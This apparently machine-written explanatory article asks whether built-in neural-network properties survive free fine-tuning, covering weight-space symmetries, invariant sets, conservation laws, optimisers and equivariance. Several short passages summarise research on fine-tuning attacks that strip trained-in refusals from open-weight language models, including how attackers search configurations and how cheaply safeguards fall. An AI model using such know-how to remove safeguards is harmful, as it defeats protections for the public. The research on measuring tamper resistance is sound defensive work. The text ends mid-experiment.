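# Do architectural constraints survive unconstrained fine-tuning of a neural network?

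## What does it mean for a built-in property to survive training?

An architectural constraint is a property that designers give a neural network through its structure or its initial weights. For example, they may leave out most of the connections between units, divide the network into separate modules, or make its response to a picture independent of where an object appears. Some researchers have also proposed structures meant to keep a model safe. Companies and private users usually train networks further on new data, often with every weight free to change. Whether the property survives that training depends largely on how the designers built it in and on what counts as survival.

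### How training changes a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Most networks consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually puts every sum through a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones on some set of data. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction and then computes the gradient again. With w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the rule is

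w ← w − η ∇L(w).

Theorists often replace this rule with gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data, so practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a single random example or a random batch of perhaps 32, 64 or 128 (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). The estimate equals the exact gradient on average, with some error at each step.

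Language models are trained in stages, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a corpus that often contains trillions of pieces. Fine-tuning then continues gradient training, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data. Some popular methods adjust only a small number of parameters. Fine-tuning is unconstrained when every weight may change freely.

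### In the code, in the starting weights, or trained in

A designer can write a property into a network's code. Convolutional networks, for years the usual choice for recognising images, are the standard example. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes two strong constraints on their weights: locality, which lets each unit read only a small patch of the image, and weight sharing, which applies the same weights to every patch. Such constraints trivially survive training. The missing connections have no weights to change, and the shared weights are a single set of numbers, so no training on any data can make them differ. Lifting the constraints requires rewriting the program. In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) converted a convolutional network into one that computed the same function but had free weights, then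 continued training. After the conversion, the structure was present only in the starting values of the weights, which further training could change.

A property that exists only in the starting weights can disappear at the first training step, and whether it does is an open question in each case. The *ConViT* network has layers that start out acting like convolutions but can change during training. They lost much of this behavior, yet ended more local than the layers of a comparable network without that start.

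Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Transformers Logical* that what happens to a built-in structure during training can depend on which weights hold it. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention sets how strongly each piece of the input influences every other piece. Two sets of weights, the queries and the keys, normally determine those strengths. Ma and colleagues worked out an attention pattern that suited a logical task and installed it either in the initial query and key weights or in a mask, a separate grid of numbers that the network adds to its attention scores. Training could change either one.

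In one task the answer depended on the product of two inputs, and the training data left out some of the possible combinations. All the networks got every seen case right. On the unseen cases, the networks with the pattern in their queries and keys scored 0%, no better than networks without any pattern, while the networks with the mask scored 100%. The gap was smaller for one of the two query-and-key methods in a task built on cyclic triples of inputs. That method averaged 59% on unseen cases, with enormous variation between runs, against 99% for the mask. Ma and colleagues suggest that learning the task overwrites the pattern in the queries and keys because they also have to represent the content of the input, which the mask does not. Training can change the mask as freely as any other weight, so its persistence is more interesting than that of a constraint in the code.

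Finally, a property can be trained in. A language model's code contains no rule about harmful requests. The model refuses them because, after pre-training, its developers trained it on human or automated judgements of which answers are acceptable, a phase that van Duijn and colleagues call preference tuning. Since this training produced the refusals and nothing in the architecture guarantees them, further training may undo them.

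### A layer with four weights

The smallest useful example is a single layer with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose a small robot has a distance sensor and a motor on each side, and the layer computes each motor command as just a weighted sum of the two sensor readings. The robot is the same on both sides, so swapping the two readings should swap the two commands.

Four weights connect the sensors to the motors, and they form a 2 by 2 matrix. Interchangeable treatment requires the two same-side weights to be equal (call them a) and the two crosswise weights to be equal (call them b), so the matrix has rows (a, b) and (b, a). *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur et al., 2017) proved more generally that a layer with any number of inputs and as many outputs treats them interchangeably if and only if all the diagonal entries of its matrix are equal and all the off-diagonal entries are equal. Two numbers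 specify a 2 by 2 matrix of this form, while an arbitrary one needs four, so the constraint set, meaning all the weight settings that satisfy the constraint, is a two-dimensional plane inside a four-dimensional space.

Mathematicians call the property equivariance. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) defines a function as equivariant if transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then transforming the output. Invariance is the special case in which transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. The robot's two commands are equivariant under a swap of the readings, and their sum is invariant.

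Training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.2. One training example has readings (1, 0), an obstacle on the left, and desired commands (3, 1). Its mirror image has readings (0, 1) and desired commands (1, 3). The gradient for each weight is the error at its output times the reading at its input. On the left-hand example the layer produces (1, 0), so the errors are −2 and −1, and only the two weights attached to the left sensor change. The table gives the matrix after one step under three arrangements.

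| One step of training on | Top row | Bottom row | Still in the constraint set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both examples, averaged, four free weights | 1.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 1.2 | yes |
| the left-hand example only, four free weights | 1.4, 0 | 0.2, 1 | no |
| the left-hand example only, a and b tied in the code | 1.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.4 | yes |

With both examples, the changes mirror one another, so the matrix keeps its form even though all four weights could have changed independently. A single training step on a lopsided example breaks the form. If the program stores only a and b, a lopsided example can't break it, because whatever the layer learns about the left also applies to the right.

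Under SGD, balanced data are not enough to keep every step inside the set. If a step samples only the left-hand example, the layer leaves the set. If the mirror image comes next, this layer returns exactly to the set, at a = 1.4 and b = 0.2, because the two examples act on different weights. If the readings overlapped, it generally would not return exactly. Some sets, called invariant sets, can be proved never to lose a layer during training once it is inside, but the proof depends on the data and the training method as well as the shape of the set.

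The same property could also be learned through training. From any four starting weights, enough steps on the two examples together bring the layer to a = 3 and b = 1. This is not guaranteed for larger networks. Nordenfors and colleagues point out that training on transformed copies of the data, the usual way to teach a symmetry, is by no means certain to yield an exactly equivariant network.

### Four measures of survival

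One can measure how far the weights are from the constraint set. After the lopsided step, the nearest matrix of the right form has a = 1.2 and b = 0.1, the averages of the two pairs. The distance to it, the square root of the summed squared differences, is 0.32, or about 18% of the size of the whole matrix. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues used a similar ratio for their released networks, dividing the size of the weights that locality would forbid by the size of all the weights. Their ratio covers only locality, so a network could score zero on it even if weights that used to be shared now differed widely.

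Violation in the outputs is measured separately from the weights' distance to their constraint set. The altered layer returns (1.4, 0.2) for the readings (1, 0), so it should return (0.2, 1.4) when the readings are swapped to (0, 1). It returns (0, 1) instead, a discrepancy of 0.45. If a later layer multiplied everything by ten, the discrepancy would grow to 4.5, but the four weights would be no further from their constraint set.

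The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, because different weights can compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys weight-space symmetries, which are transformations of the weights that leave a network's loss unchanged. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. These symmetries differ from equivariance, which describes what happens when the input changes rather than the weights.

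*A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) shows how such a symmetry can make a measurement misleading. Part of the network had the same matrix form as the robot's layer, but for three interchangeable inputs instead of two. Xie and Smidt trained the network under the constraint until it settled on a poor solution, then freed the weights and continued training. The violation of equivariance in the outputs rose, then fell back to zero as the network reached a different constraint set, with its units in another order. Measuring only the distance from the original set would have wrongly suggested that the outputs were no longer equivariant.

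Neither measure shows whether the property still serves its designer's purpose. The robot's designer presumably wanted it to handle obstacles on the right after practice with obstacles on the left. One tied step on the left-hand example lowers the loss on the unseen right-hand example from 2.5 to 1.6, while one free step leaves it at 2.5. Here the free step breaks the constraint and defeats its purpose, but the purpose can also fail while the constraint holds. If the left wheel wears down, equal commands no longer drive the robot straight, so a perfectly symmetric layer steers it into the wall.

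A trained-in property such as refusal has no constraint set, so researchers can mostly measure only whether it still serves its purpose. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts a language model's safeguards as broken when the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In the main comparison, a model may lose at most 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. *TamperBench* found that fine-tuning can also produce models that look harmful by the usual scores but may be too damaged to give anyone practical help. The limit on lost ability excludes such models, which makes the measure stricter than a count of refusals.

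The last measure is the number of training steps until failure. For an attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful data, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define it in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* as the first step at which the expected loss on those data falls to a chosen threshold. The number is meaningful only if one also specifies which weights may change, the optimiser, the step sizes and the sampling. If failure in the robot's layer means a distance of more than 1 from the constraint set, repeated training on the left-hand example causes failure at step 5 with a learning rate of 0.2 and at step 10 with a rate of 0.1.

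How quickly training changes a network also depends, less obviously, on the scale of its weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. The settings u = v = 1 and u = 2, v = 0.5 give the same function, so changing one to the other is a function-preserving rescaling, another of the weight-space symmetries. If we train both to output 2 for an input of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the first network's output from 1 to 1.21 and the second's from 1 to about 1.44. Rosati and colleagues prove more generally that a guarantee based only on something such rescalings leave unchanged cannot ensure more steps than the fastest version of the network needs. Even an attack that requires thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

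### Ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning aimed at removal

Adapting the robot to a corridor with obstacles only on the left will break the symmetry of its layer, whether someone does this by accident or chooses the data for that purpose. The gradient steps are identical, but the two cases call for different evidence. Hossain and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. In accidental tampering, a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless application and weakens its safeguards as a side effect. In malicious tampering, someone who holds the weights wants harmful or unrestricted behaviour and may use any method to get it.

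Ordinary fine-tuning uses typical data and settings, so an average over several runs fairly summarizes its effect on a property. That average is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by trying many settings and keeping the one that works. Hossain and colleagues therefore search through 40 configurations for each combination of model and attack, and report the most harmful result that stays within the limit on how much ability the model may lose. A property may pass the ordinary test and fail this one, so a claim that it "survives fine-tuning" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of fine-tuning.

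## When does gradient descent leave a structure exactly in place?

The robot's layer left its constraint set after one lopsided example because only the balance of the data had kept it there. Weight-space symmetries produce other structures that stay exactly in place on any examples, in any order and at any step size, even though every weight is free to change.

### Why training cannot leave the fixed points of a symmetry

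Let R be an orthogonal matrix acting on the weights. Orthogonal matrices can swap weights, flip their signs or rotate them, but they preserve all lengths and angles. Suppose R leaves the loss L unchanged, so L(Rw) = L(w) for every weight vector w.

A small move d from w changes the loss by about ∇L(w) · d. The matching move Rd from Rw changes it by about ∇L(Rw) · Rd, and the symmetry makes the two changes equal. Since R preserves lengths and angles, ∇L(w) · d also equals R∇L(w) · Rd. So ∇L(Rw) and R∇L(w) have the same product with Rd for every d, which means they are the same vector:

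∇L(Rw) = R∇L(w).

At a point that R leaves where it is, Rw = w, and the equation reduces to ∇L(w) = R∇L(w). R leaves the gradient where it is too. After one training step,

R(w − η∇L(w)) = Rw − ηR∇L(w) = w − η∇L(w),

so the new weights are again a fixed point of R. The fixed points therefore form an invariant set.

This holds for any step size. It also holds for any choice of batch, provided the loss on each single example has the symmetry, as it does whenever R leaves the network's function unchanged. The robot's layer fails that condition because its symmetry exchanges the two examples, which preserves their average loss but not the loss on either one. That is why full gradient descent kept the layer's form and SGD did not. (The next section deals with such symmetries of the data.) *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) proves a slightly more general version for SGD, in which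 the symmetry need only be approximate near the set, as long as the violation becomes negligible compared with the distance to the set.

### Identical neurons, dead neurons and single connections

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, whose output is v₁σ(w₁x) + v₂σ(w₂x), where σ is the nonlinear activation function, the w's are incoming weights and the v's are outgoing weights. If e is the error at the output, the gradient for each outgoing weight v is e σ(wx), and the gradient for each incoming weight w is e v σ′(wx) x.

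If w₁ = w₂ and v₁ = v₂, these formulas give both neurons the same gradients on every example, so they stay identical and together compute only what a single neuron could. The underlying symmetry is that swapping the two neurons leaves the network's output unchanged. Both pairs of weights must match. If only the incoming weights match, the factor v differs between the neurons, and they generally separate at the first step.

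A dead neuron is one whose incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. It stays dead if the activation function σ is zero at zero, as tanh and most modern choices are, because the gradient for the outgoing weights v contains the factor σ(0) = 0 and the gradient for the incoming weights and bias contains the factor v = 0. Zeroing only the incoming side or only the outgoing side is not enough. For example, a neuron with zero outgoing weights but nonzero incoming ones still produces an activation, so its outgoing weights start to move immediately. The symmetry here flips the signs of all the neuron's weights at once. It is exact for tanh but approximate near zero for functions such as GELU, and Chen and colleagues need their weaker condition to handle the approximate case.

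A neuron with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative sums with zero, can also die for a reason unrelated to symmetry. If its weighted sum is negative on every training example, its output and all its gradients are zero. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) analyses a model with a single such neuron, equal starting weights and a target output of 1. In this model, the neuron can die only at step sizes above about 1.6. Because this kind of death depends on the data, fine-tuning can revive the neuron if a new input makes the sum positive.

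No symmetry keeps the weight of a single missing connection at zero. The gradient for a weight is the error signal at the receiving neuron times the activation of the sending neuron, and both are usually nonzero when the two neurons are active. In the robot's layer, one step on the balanced pair of examples moved both crosswise weights away from zero. A modular design that only starts with zeros between its modules can lose them in the same way, since each zero is a connection between active neurons. Zeros can last when they cover everything going into and out of a neuron, as discussed later for pruned filters.

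Ordinary networks contain many of these invariant sets. Chen and colleagues count (m − 1)k sets with a dead neuron and (m − 1)k(k − 1)/2 with an identical pair in a fully connected network with m layers of weights and k neurons in each hidden layer. A network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons per hidden layer has 200 sets of the first kind and 9,900 of the second. Connections that skip a layer make the conditions stricter.

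### Ziyin's theorem on mirror symmetries

Both the swap and the sign flip are reflections. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) treats all reflections together. Let the columns of a matrix O be perpendicular unit vectors along the directions that a reflection reverses. The reflection is then R = I − 2OOᵀ, and a point w lies on the mirror when Oᵀw = 0. The paper's loss is ℓ(w) + γ‖w‖², where the second term is weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. If ℓ(Rw) = ℓ(w) for every w, four things follow.

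1. On the mirror, the gradient has no component along the reversed directions, whatever the value of γ. Training that reaches the mirror stays on it.
2. On the mirror, the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ, which describes its curvature, splits into two separate blocks, one for the reversed directions and one for the rest.
3. For any point off the mirror there is a γ₀ such that, with any stronger decay, the nearest point on the mirror has a lower total loss.
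4. There is a γ₁ such that, with any stronger decay, every minimum of the total loss lies on the mirror. This part assumes that the curvature of ℓ never falls below some fixed value.

Part 1 follows from the fixed-point argument again. Part 3 holds because moving a distance s onto the mirror reduces the penalty by γs², which outweighs any fixed rise in ℓ once γ is large enough. For part 4, strong enough decay makes the total loss convex, with a single minimum. The mirror image of a minimum is also a minimum, so this single minimum must lie on the mirror. Decay that strong is useless in practice, because in a tanh network the same reasoning applies to the sign flip of every hidden neuron and forces all their weights to zero. We would need experiments to tell whether ordinary decay has a similar effect on a few neurons.

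The theorem connects three symmetries to three kinds of structure. Rescaling by −1 flips the signs of the weights involved. This reflection leaves those weights unchanged only when they are all zero, so rescaling symmetry leads to sparsity. Rotation symmetry means that the loss is the same for a weight matrix W and any rotated or reflected copy of it. If nᵀW = 0 for some nonzero vector n, this remains true throughout training, so rotation symmetry leads to low rank. Permutation symmetry leads to duplicate neurons. Ziyin stresses that these structures come from the reflections, not from the continuous families of symmetries. For instance, doubling one weight and halving another is not an orthogonal map, so the argument does not cover it.

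### When the set draws nearby weights in

A trained network is rarely exactly on a mirror, so it matters what happens close by. Let s be a small displacement in one reversed direction. The loss is the same at s and −s, so near the mirror it is roughly a constant plus ½hs², where h is the curvature in that direction, and a training step gives

s ← (1 − ηh)s.

Under full gradient descent with small steps, s shrinks if h is positive and grows if h is negative. Weight decay adds to h, so it can make a mirror that repels nearby weights attract them instead.

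Under SGD the curvature h varies from batch to batch, so each step multiplies s by a different factor 1 − ηh. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so whether s shrinks over many steps depends on the average of log|1 − ηh|. *Symmetry Induces Structure* uses the exact condition from *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that s converges to zero in probability if and only if this average is negative. Applying the condition to a real network assumes that the other weights change slowly over those steps.

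Suppose the step size is 0.5 and each batch has curvature +1.5 or −1.6 with equal chance. The mean curvature is −0.05, so full gradient descent multiplies s by 1.025 at every step and escapes, growing s about twelvefold in 100 steps. SGD multiplies s by either 0.25 or 1.8 at each step. The logarithms of these factors, −1.39 and 0.59, average about −0.40, so a typical run shrinks s by about a third per step and by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ over 100 steps. The mean of s over all possible runs still grows by 2.5% per step, but all of that growth comes from a tiny fraction of runs that draw unusually many batches with negative curvature.

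With these curvatures, SGD is drawn towards the mirror at step sizes between about 0.042 and 0.93, and below 0.042 it escapes just as full gradient descent does. Larger batches weaken the effect. Averaging two examples at each step changes the average logarithm from −0.40 to −0.19. Fine-tuning at a much lower learning rate than the original training used may therefore release a network from a structure that the original training had drawn it towards, though no learning rate can release a network that is exactly on the mirror.

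### Collapse in trained networks

Chen and colleagues looked for this attraction, which they call stochastic collapse, in two standard convolutional image classifiers. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with GELU in place of ReLU, and grouped the neurons of each layer by the similarity of their weights. In many layers they found large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming weights and, as the swap symmetry requires, nearly the same outgoing weights.

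They also counted the independent neurons in each layer. A neuron counted as vanished if the norm of its weights was below 10% of the largest in the layer, and two counted as identical if they differed by at most about 10%. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. One large drop occurred in VGG-16 where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which suggests that the network needed few of the extra channels. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects than in the simple calculation above.

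In another experiment, they lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at different times. Networks that had spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons and ended with better test accuracy, even though loss and accuracy had levelled off long before. Their explanation, worked out for a two-layer linear network, is that some of the sets stop attracting the weights after the rate drops. The weights then escape, but they take longer if they have come closer to the set. The 10% thresholds don't show how many neurons in the real networks were close enough to stay together through a long fine-tuning run.

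These experiments varied the learning rate but kept the symmetry fixed, whereas Ziyin varied the symmetry. Ordinary linear regression trained with SGD never became sparse at any learning rate. When Ziyin replaced each weight with a product of two weights, which adds a rescaling symmetry without changing what the model can express, the model became sparser as the learning rate rose. A product of two 200 by 200 matrices lost rank when the noise was strong, but stayed at full rank when Ziyin removed the rotation symmetry. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, neurons near the output formed blocks with strongly correlated activity when ordinary weight decay was on, and very rarely when it was off.

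In the experiment closest to fine-tuning, Ziyin trained a small regression model on ten tasks in a row, starting each task from the weights of the one before. The number of parameters with vanishing gradients rose steadily from task to task in the version with products of weights, but not in ordinary regression. Adding a little random noise to every gradient fixed the problem, and so did shifting each weight by a small fixed random amount, which removes the symmetry. Either change can also remove a structure that a designer wants to keep.

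### Quantities that gradient flow keeps constant

A mirror symmetry preserves only the points on the mirror, but some continuous symmetries preserve a quantity at whatever value it starts with. In the two-weight network f = uv, with target y and loss ½(uv − y)², let r = uv − y be the error. The gradients are rv for u and ru for v. Under gradient flow, u² and v² both change at the rate −2ruv, so u² − v² stays constant. This difference is 0 for the first of the two starts compared earlier, (1, 1), and 3.75 for the second, (2, 0.5). With a target of 2, gradient flow takes the first to about (1.41, 1.41) and the second to about (2.15, 0.93), which compute the same function but keep their original differences.

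Medeiros (2026) shows in *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* that gradient flow keeps L − 1 quantities constant in an L-layer ReLU network without biases. Each quantity is the difference between the sums of squared weights in two neighbouring layers. If these sums are equal at the start, gradient flow should therefore keep them equal.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that every independent conserved quantity comes with a symmetry, but some symmetries conserve nothing. This differs from Noether's theorem in physics, by which every continuous symmetry of a suitable system yields a conserved quantity. In gradient flow, a symmetry yields one only if the direction in which it moves the weights is the gradient of some function. Their example is a linear network with two 2 by 2 weight matrices, which has four independent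 one-parameter symmetries but only three conserved quantities. The symmetry that rotates both matrices together has no corresponding conserved quantity.

These laws are also more fragile than mirrors, because they depend on infinitely small steps. For the two-weight network, Hofmann derives the exact effect of a finite step:

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

From the start (2, 0.5), with η = 0.1 and r = −1, one step reduces the imbalance from 3.75 to 3.7125. An imbalance of zero stays at zero at any step size. When u = v, this follows from symmetry, because swapping the two weights doesn't change the model and so equal weights get equal updates. A nonzero imbalance shrinks while the error is nonzero, provided that ηr is not too large, and stops changing when the error reaches zero.

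In larger networks, each step shifts Medeiros's quantities by η² times the difference between the two layers' squared gradient norms, where η is the learning rate. The total shift over a training run scaled as only about η^1.1 to η^1.6, so cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces it by a factor of roughly 13 to 40. Fine-tuning with small steps should therefore preserve the balance between layers well.

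With large steps, the change in the imbalance is no longer small. Full-batch gradient descent often reaches the edge of stability, where the largest curvature is close to 2/η for step size η and the weights oscillate. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) shows that in the two-weight network these oscillations shrink the imbalance, but usually die out before it reaches zero. For a target y, the final imbalance is at most 2√(1/η² − y²), which is about 3.46 for a step size of 0.5 and a target of 1. Hofmann finds that if the targets have persistent noise, the imbalance doesn't settle but keeps shrinking as long as the average of log|1 − η²r²| is negative. With the same step size and target and a noise level of 0.1, it halves about every 140 steps.

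### What practical training does to each guarantee

*Neural Mechanics* (2020) lists four departures from gradient flow that break its conservation laws in practice: weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite steps. The structures on mirrors survive all four. Adam, dropout and independent noise each break some of these structures. The table shows the effect on a network that starts exactly in the structure.

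| Added to training | Identical neurons | Dead neuron | Low rank from rotation symmetry | u² − v² in f = uv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite steps | stay identical | stays dead | kept | drifts, usually towards zero |
| Weight decay | stay identical | stays dead | kept | shrinks towards zero |
| Momentum, starting from zero | stay identical | stays dead | kept | drifts |
| Adam, starting from zero | stay identical | stays dead | lost | drifts |
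| Dropout of hidden neurons | separate | stays dead | lost | finite-step drift only |
| Independent noise on each weight | separate | revives | lost | drifts |

Momentum moves the weights along a running average of past gradients. If all those gradients respect the symmetry, so does their average, but a velocity left over from earlier training may not. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) derives conservation laws of a different form for gradient flow with momentum, again only for continuous time.

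Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so that weights with small and large gradients move by similar amounts. Because Adam scales each weight separately, it preserves only symmetries that don't mix weights together. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that the only orthogonal maps Adam preserves are those that reorder weights and flip signs, such as swapping two neurons or flipping the signs of one neuron's weights. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) adds the condition that the running average and running estimate must share the symmetry, since they affect later steps. A fine-tuning run with a fresh optimiser meets this condition because both start at zero.

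Under a rotation symmetry, gradient descent preserves a matrix's low rank, but Adam can destroy it. Take a matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 6), which has rank one because the second row is twice the first. The symmetry makes the gradient's second row twice its first as well, say (1, 1) and (2, 2). A gradient step of 0.1 gives (0.9, 2.9) and (1.8, 5.8), which still has rank one. Adam's first step moves every entry by about 0.1 and gives (0.9, 2.9) and (1.9, 5.9), which has rank two.

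Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, observed the same break in transformers. Attention depends on the query and key weights only through their product, so rotating both together does not change the model's function. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by such a rotation. The two remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. Adam does not guarantee that low-rank structure stays exactly in place, but weight decay can still push the weights towards it. In Ziyin's small transformers, trained with Adam on all the data at once, stronger weight decay led to query and key matrices of lower rank.

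Adam also breaks the conservation laws. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) reports numerical evidence that two-layer linear networks with more than two weights conserve nothing under an idealised continuous version of Adam. In the two-weight network, both weights move at the same speed, so |u| − |v| stays constant instead of u² − v².

Dropout sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step. If it drops one of two identical neurons, only the other receives a gradient, so they are no longer identical. A dead neuron contributes nothing whether or not dropout drops it, so it remains dead.

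The exact guarantee is a problem for engineers who widen a network by copying neurons, because the copies stay useless until something separates them. *Net2Net* (2015) recommended adding a little noise to the copies unless the training includes dropout, and *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes the same remedy for language models. In *SPARKLING*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) doubled the width of parts of a 2.5-billion-parameter language model halfway through its training. Copies with matching incoming and outgoing weights received identical gradients and stayed coupled, both under a variant of Adam and under Muon, a newer optimiser that, unlike Adam, respects rotations. Copying this way gave clearly worse results than starting the new weights at random values or zero. To separate the copies, Yu and colleagues reset the optimiser's averages for the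 new weights only and temporarily gave those weights a different learning rate.

Other networks leave the same kind of set after very small perturbations. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) describes a convolutional network that started with identical features in every layer. Training failed when the computation was deterministic. With 1% dropout, the network reached 95.5% accuracy, as good as from an ordinary random start, and even rounding differences between runs on a graphics processor were enough to separate the features. The coupled copies in the language model presumably had rounding errors too. The difference may be in the curvature around each set. A rounding error grows quickly if the set repels strongly, as it probably does when every feature in a network is the same and the loss is still high. If the set attracts or repels only weakly, the error may stay too small to matter for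 a very long time.

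## Does a symmetric network stay symmetric when its weights are free?

Unlike the weight-space symmetries of the last section, equivariance also involves the data, so whether it survives free training depends on what the data contain. As with the robot's layer, deep networks of any width can stay equivariant if the data are balanced at every training step and the architecture suits the symmetry. For very wide, shallow networks trained in very small steps, the data only have to be balanced on average.

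### How balanced data remove the lopsided part of the gradient

Nordenfors and colleagues compare training a symmetric network with every layer constrained to be equivariant against training it with free layers on fully augmented data. Such data include every transformed version of each example, all with equal weight. The networks can have any depth and width, but their activation functions must commute with the transformations, and the loss must stay the same when a prediction and its target are transformed together.

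Write A for all the layers of the network, g for a transformation and gA for the layers transformed to match. For the robot, gA is the matrix A with its rows swapped and its columns swapped. Transforming the data has the same effect on the loss as transforming the layers the opposite way, so an average over transformed data equals an average over transformed layers:

R_aug(A) = average over all g of R(gA),

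where R is the expected loss on the original data. If A is symmetric, gA = A for every g, and differentiating gives

∇R_aug(A) = Π ∇R(A),

where Π is the projection onto the equivariant layers. In the robot's layer, Π replaces the two same-side entries by their average and does the same with the two crosswise entries. The left-hand example alone has a gradient with rows (−2, 0) and (−1, 0). Π turns this into (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1), which is exactly the gradient for the balanced pair.

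Augmentation therefore removes the part of the gradient that would break the symmetry and keeps the rest. Under gradient flow, free layers that start symmetric follow the same path as constrained ones, though perhaps at a different speed. The robot's layer moves twice as fast when a and b are tied in the code, because each stored number controls two weights.

### Architectures that do not suit the symmetry

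A network with free weights usually still has some architecture, such as convolutions or missing connections. The argument then requires what Nordenfors and colleagues call the compatibility condition. One projection maps any layers to the nearest ones the architecture allows, and another maps them to the nearest equivariant ones. The condition holds if the two projections commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result.

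Suppose the robot has no connection from its left sensor to its right motor, so the bottom-left entry of the matrix is always zero. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) already has a zero there, so deleting that entry changes nothing, and projecting the matrix to make it equivariant gives rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If we project first and then delete the entry, we get rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), so the condition fails.

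In this architecture, the equivariant matrices have equal diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, one training step on the balanced pair gives a matrix with rows (1.2, 0.1) and (0, 1.2). The layer is no longer equivariant, even though the data are balanced, because the architecture has one trainable off-diagonal connection but lacks its mirror image.

The condition holds if transforming an allowed layer gives another allowed layer. Nordenfors and colleagues show that this is true of fully connected, residual, attention and recurrent layers for the usual transformations. For quarter-turns of an image, it is also true of convolutions with cross-shaped filters, but not of convolutions whose filters include one corner and leave out another.

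When the condition holds, the constrained network and the free network trained on augmented data have the same symmetric stationary points, the symmetric weight settings at which the gradient is zero and training stops. Without augmentation, every symmetric stationary point of the free network is still one for the constrained network, but the constrained network may have others, because the free network's gradient can have an asymmetric part that the constraint removes. The weights of a constrained network that has finished training may therefore start changing again once the constraint is lifted, even on the same data.

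The whole symmetric set stays invariant only if matching weights are also updated at the same rate. Suppose the robot's program stores half of the top-left weight and doubles it before use. Each training step then moves that weight four times as far as its partner, and the balanced step from a = 1 gives diagonal entries of 1.8 and 1.2. The stationary points remain the same, since a zero gradient produces no update at any rate.

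### A stable point can become unstable

Even if the free network shares a stationary point with the constrained one, it may not stay there. Nordenfors and colleagues construct an example with a deliberately artificial loss, and a version with two inputs is enough to show the problem. The network outputs exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and the loss is minus the product of output and label. The inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label −1, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label 1. Swapping the two inputs leaves this data set unchanged, and the average loss is

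L = sinh(w₁) sinh(w₂).

The constrained network has w₁ = w₂ = s, so its loss is sinh²(s), which is lowest at s = 0. The free network can also move along w₂ = −w₁, where the loss is −sinh²(w₁) and falls in both directions from zero. So the origin is a minimum for the constrained network but a saddle point for the free one.

Exact gradient descent from equal weights keeps them equal, so it never reaches the lower loss available when they differ. But near the origin, each step of size η multiplies any difference between the weights by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, a difference of 10⁻⁷ grows to about 1 in roughly 170 steps. In the last section's terms, the symmetric set is a mirror with negative curvature in the reversed direction.

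Nordenfors and colleagues prove that if a symmetric point is strictly stable for the free network trained on augmented data, it is also strictly stable for the constrained network. They also show that when the asymmetric part of the weights has a small size ε, it changes the motion of the symmetric part during training only by an amount of order ε².

### Balanced data in unbalanced batches

These theorems don't cover SGD, whose random batches are rarely balanced even when the whole data set is. Nordenfors and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using quarter-turns as the symmetry. They trained 30 convolutional networks with cross-shaped filters under the constraint for 250 passes through the data, then freed the weights and continued training on augmented data.

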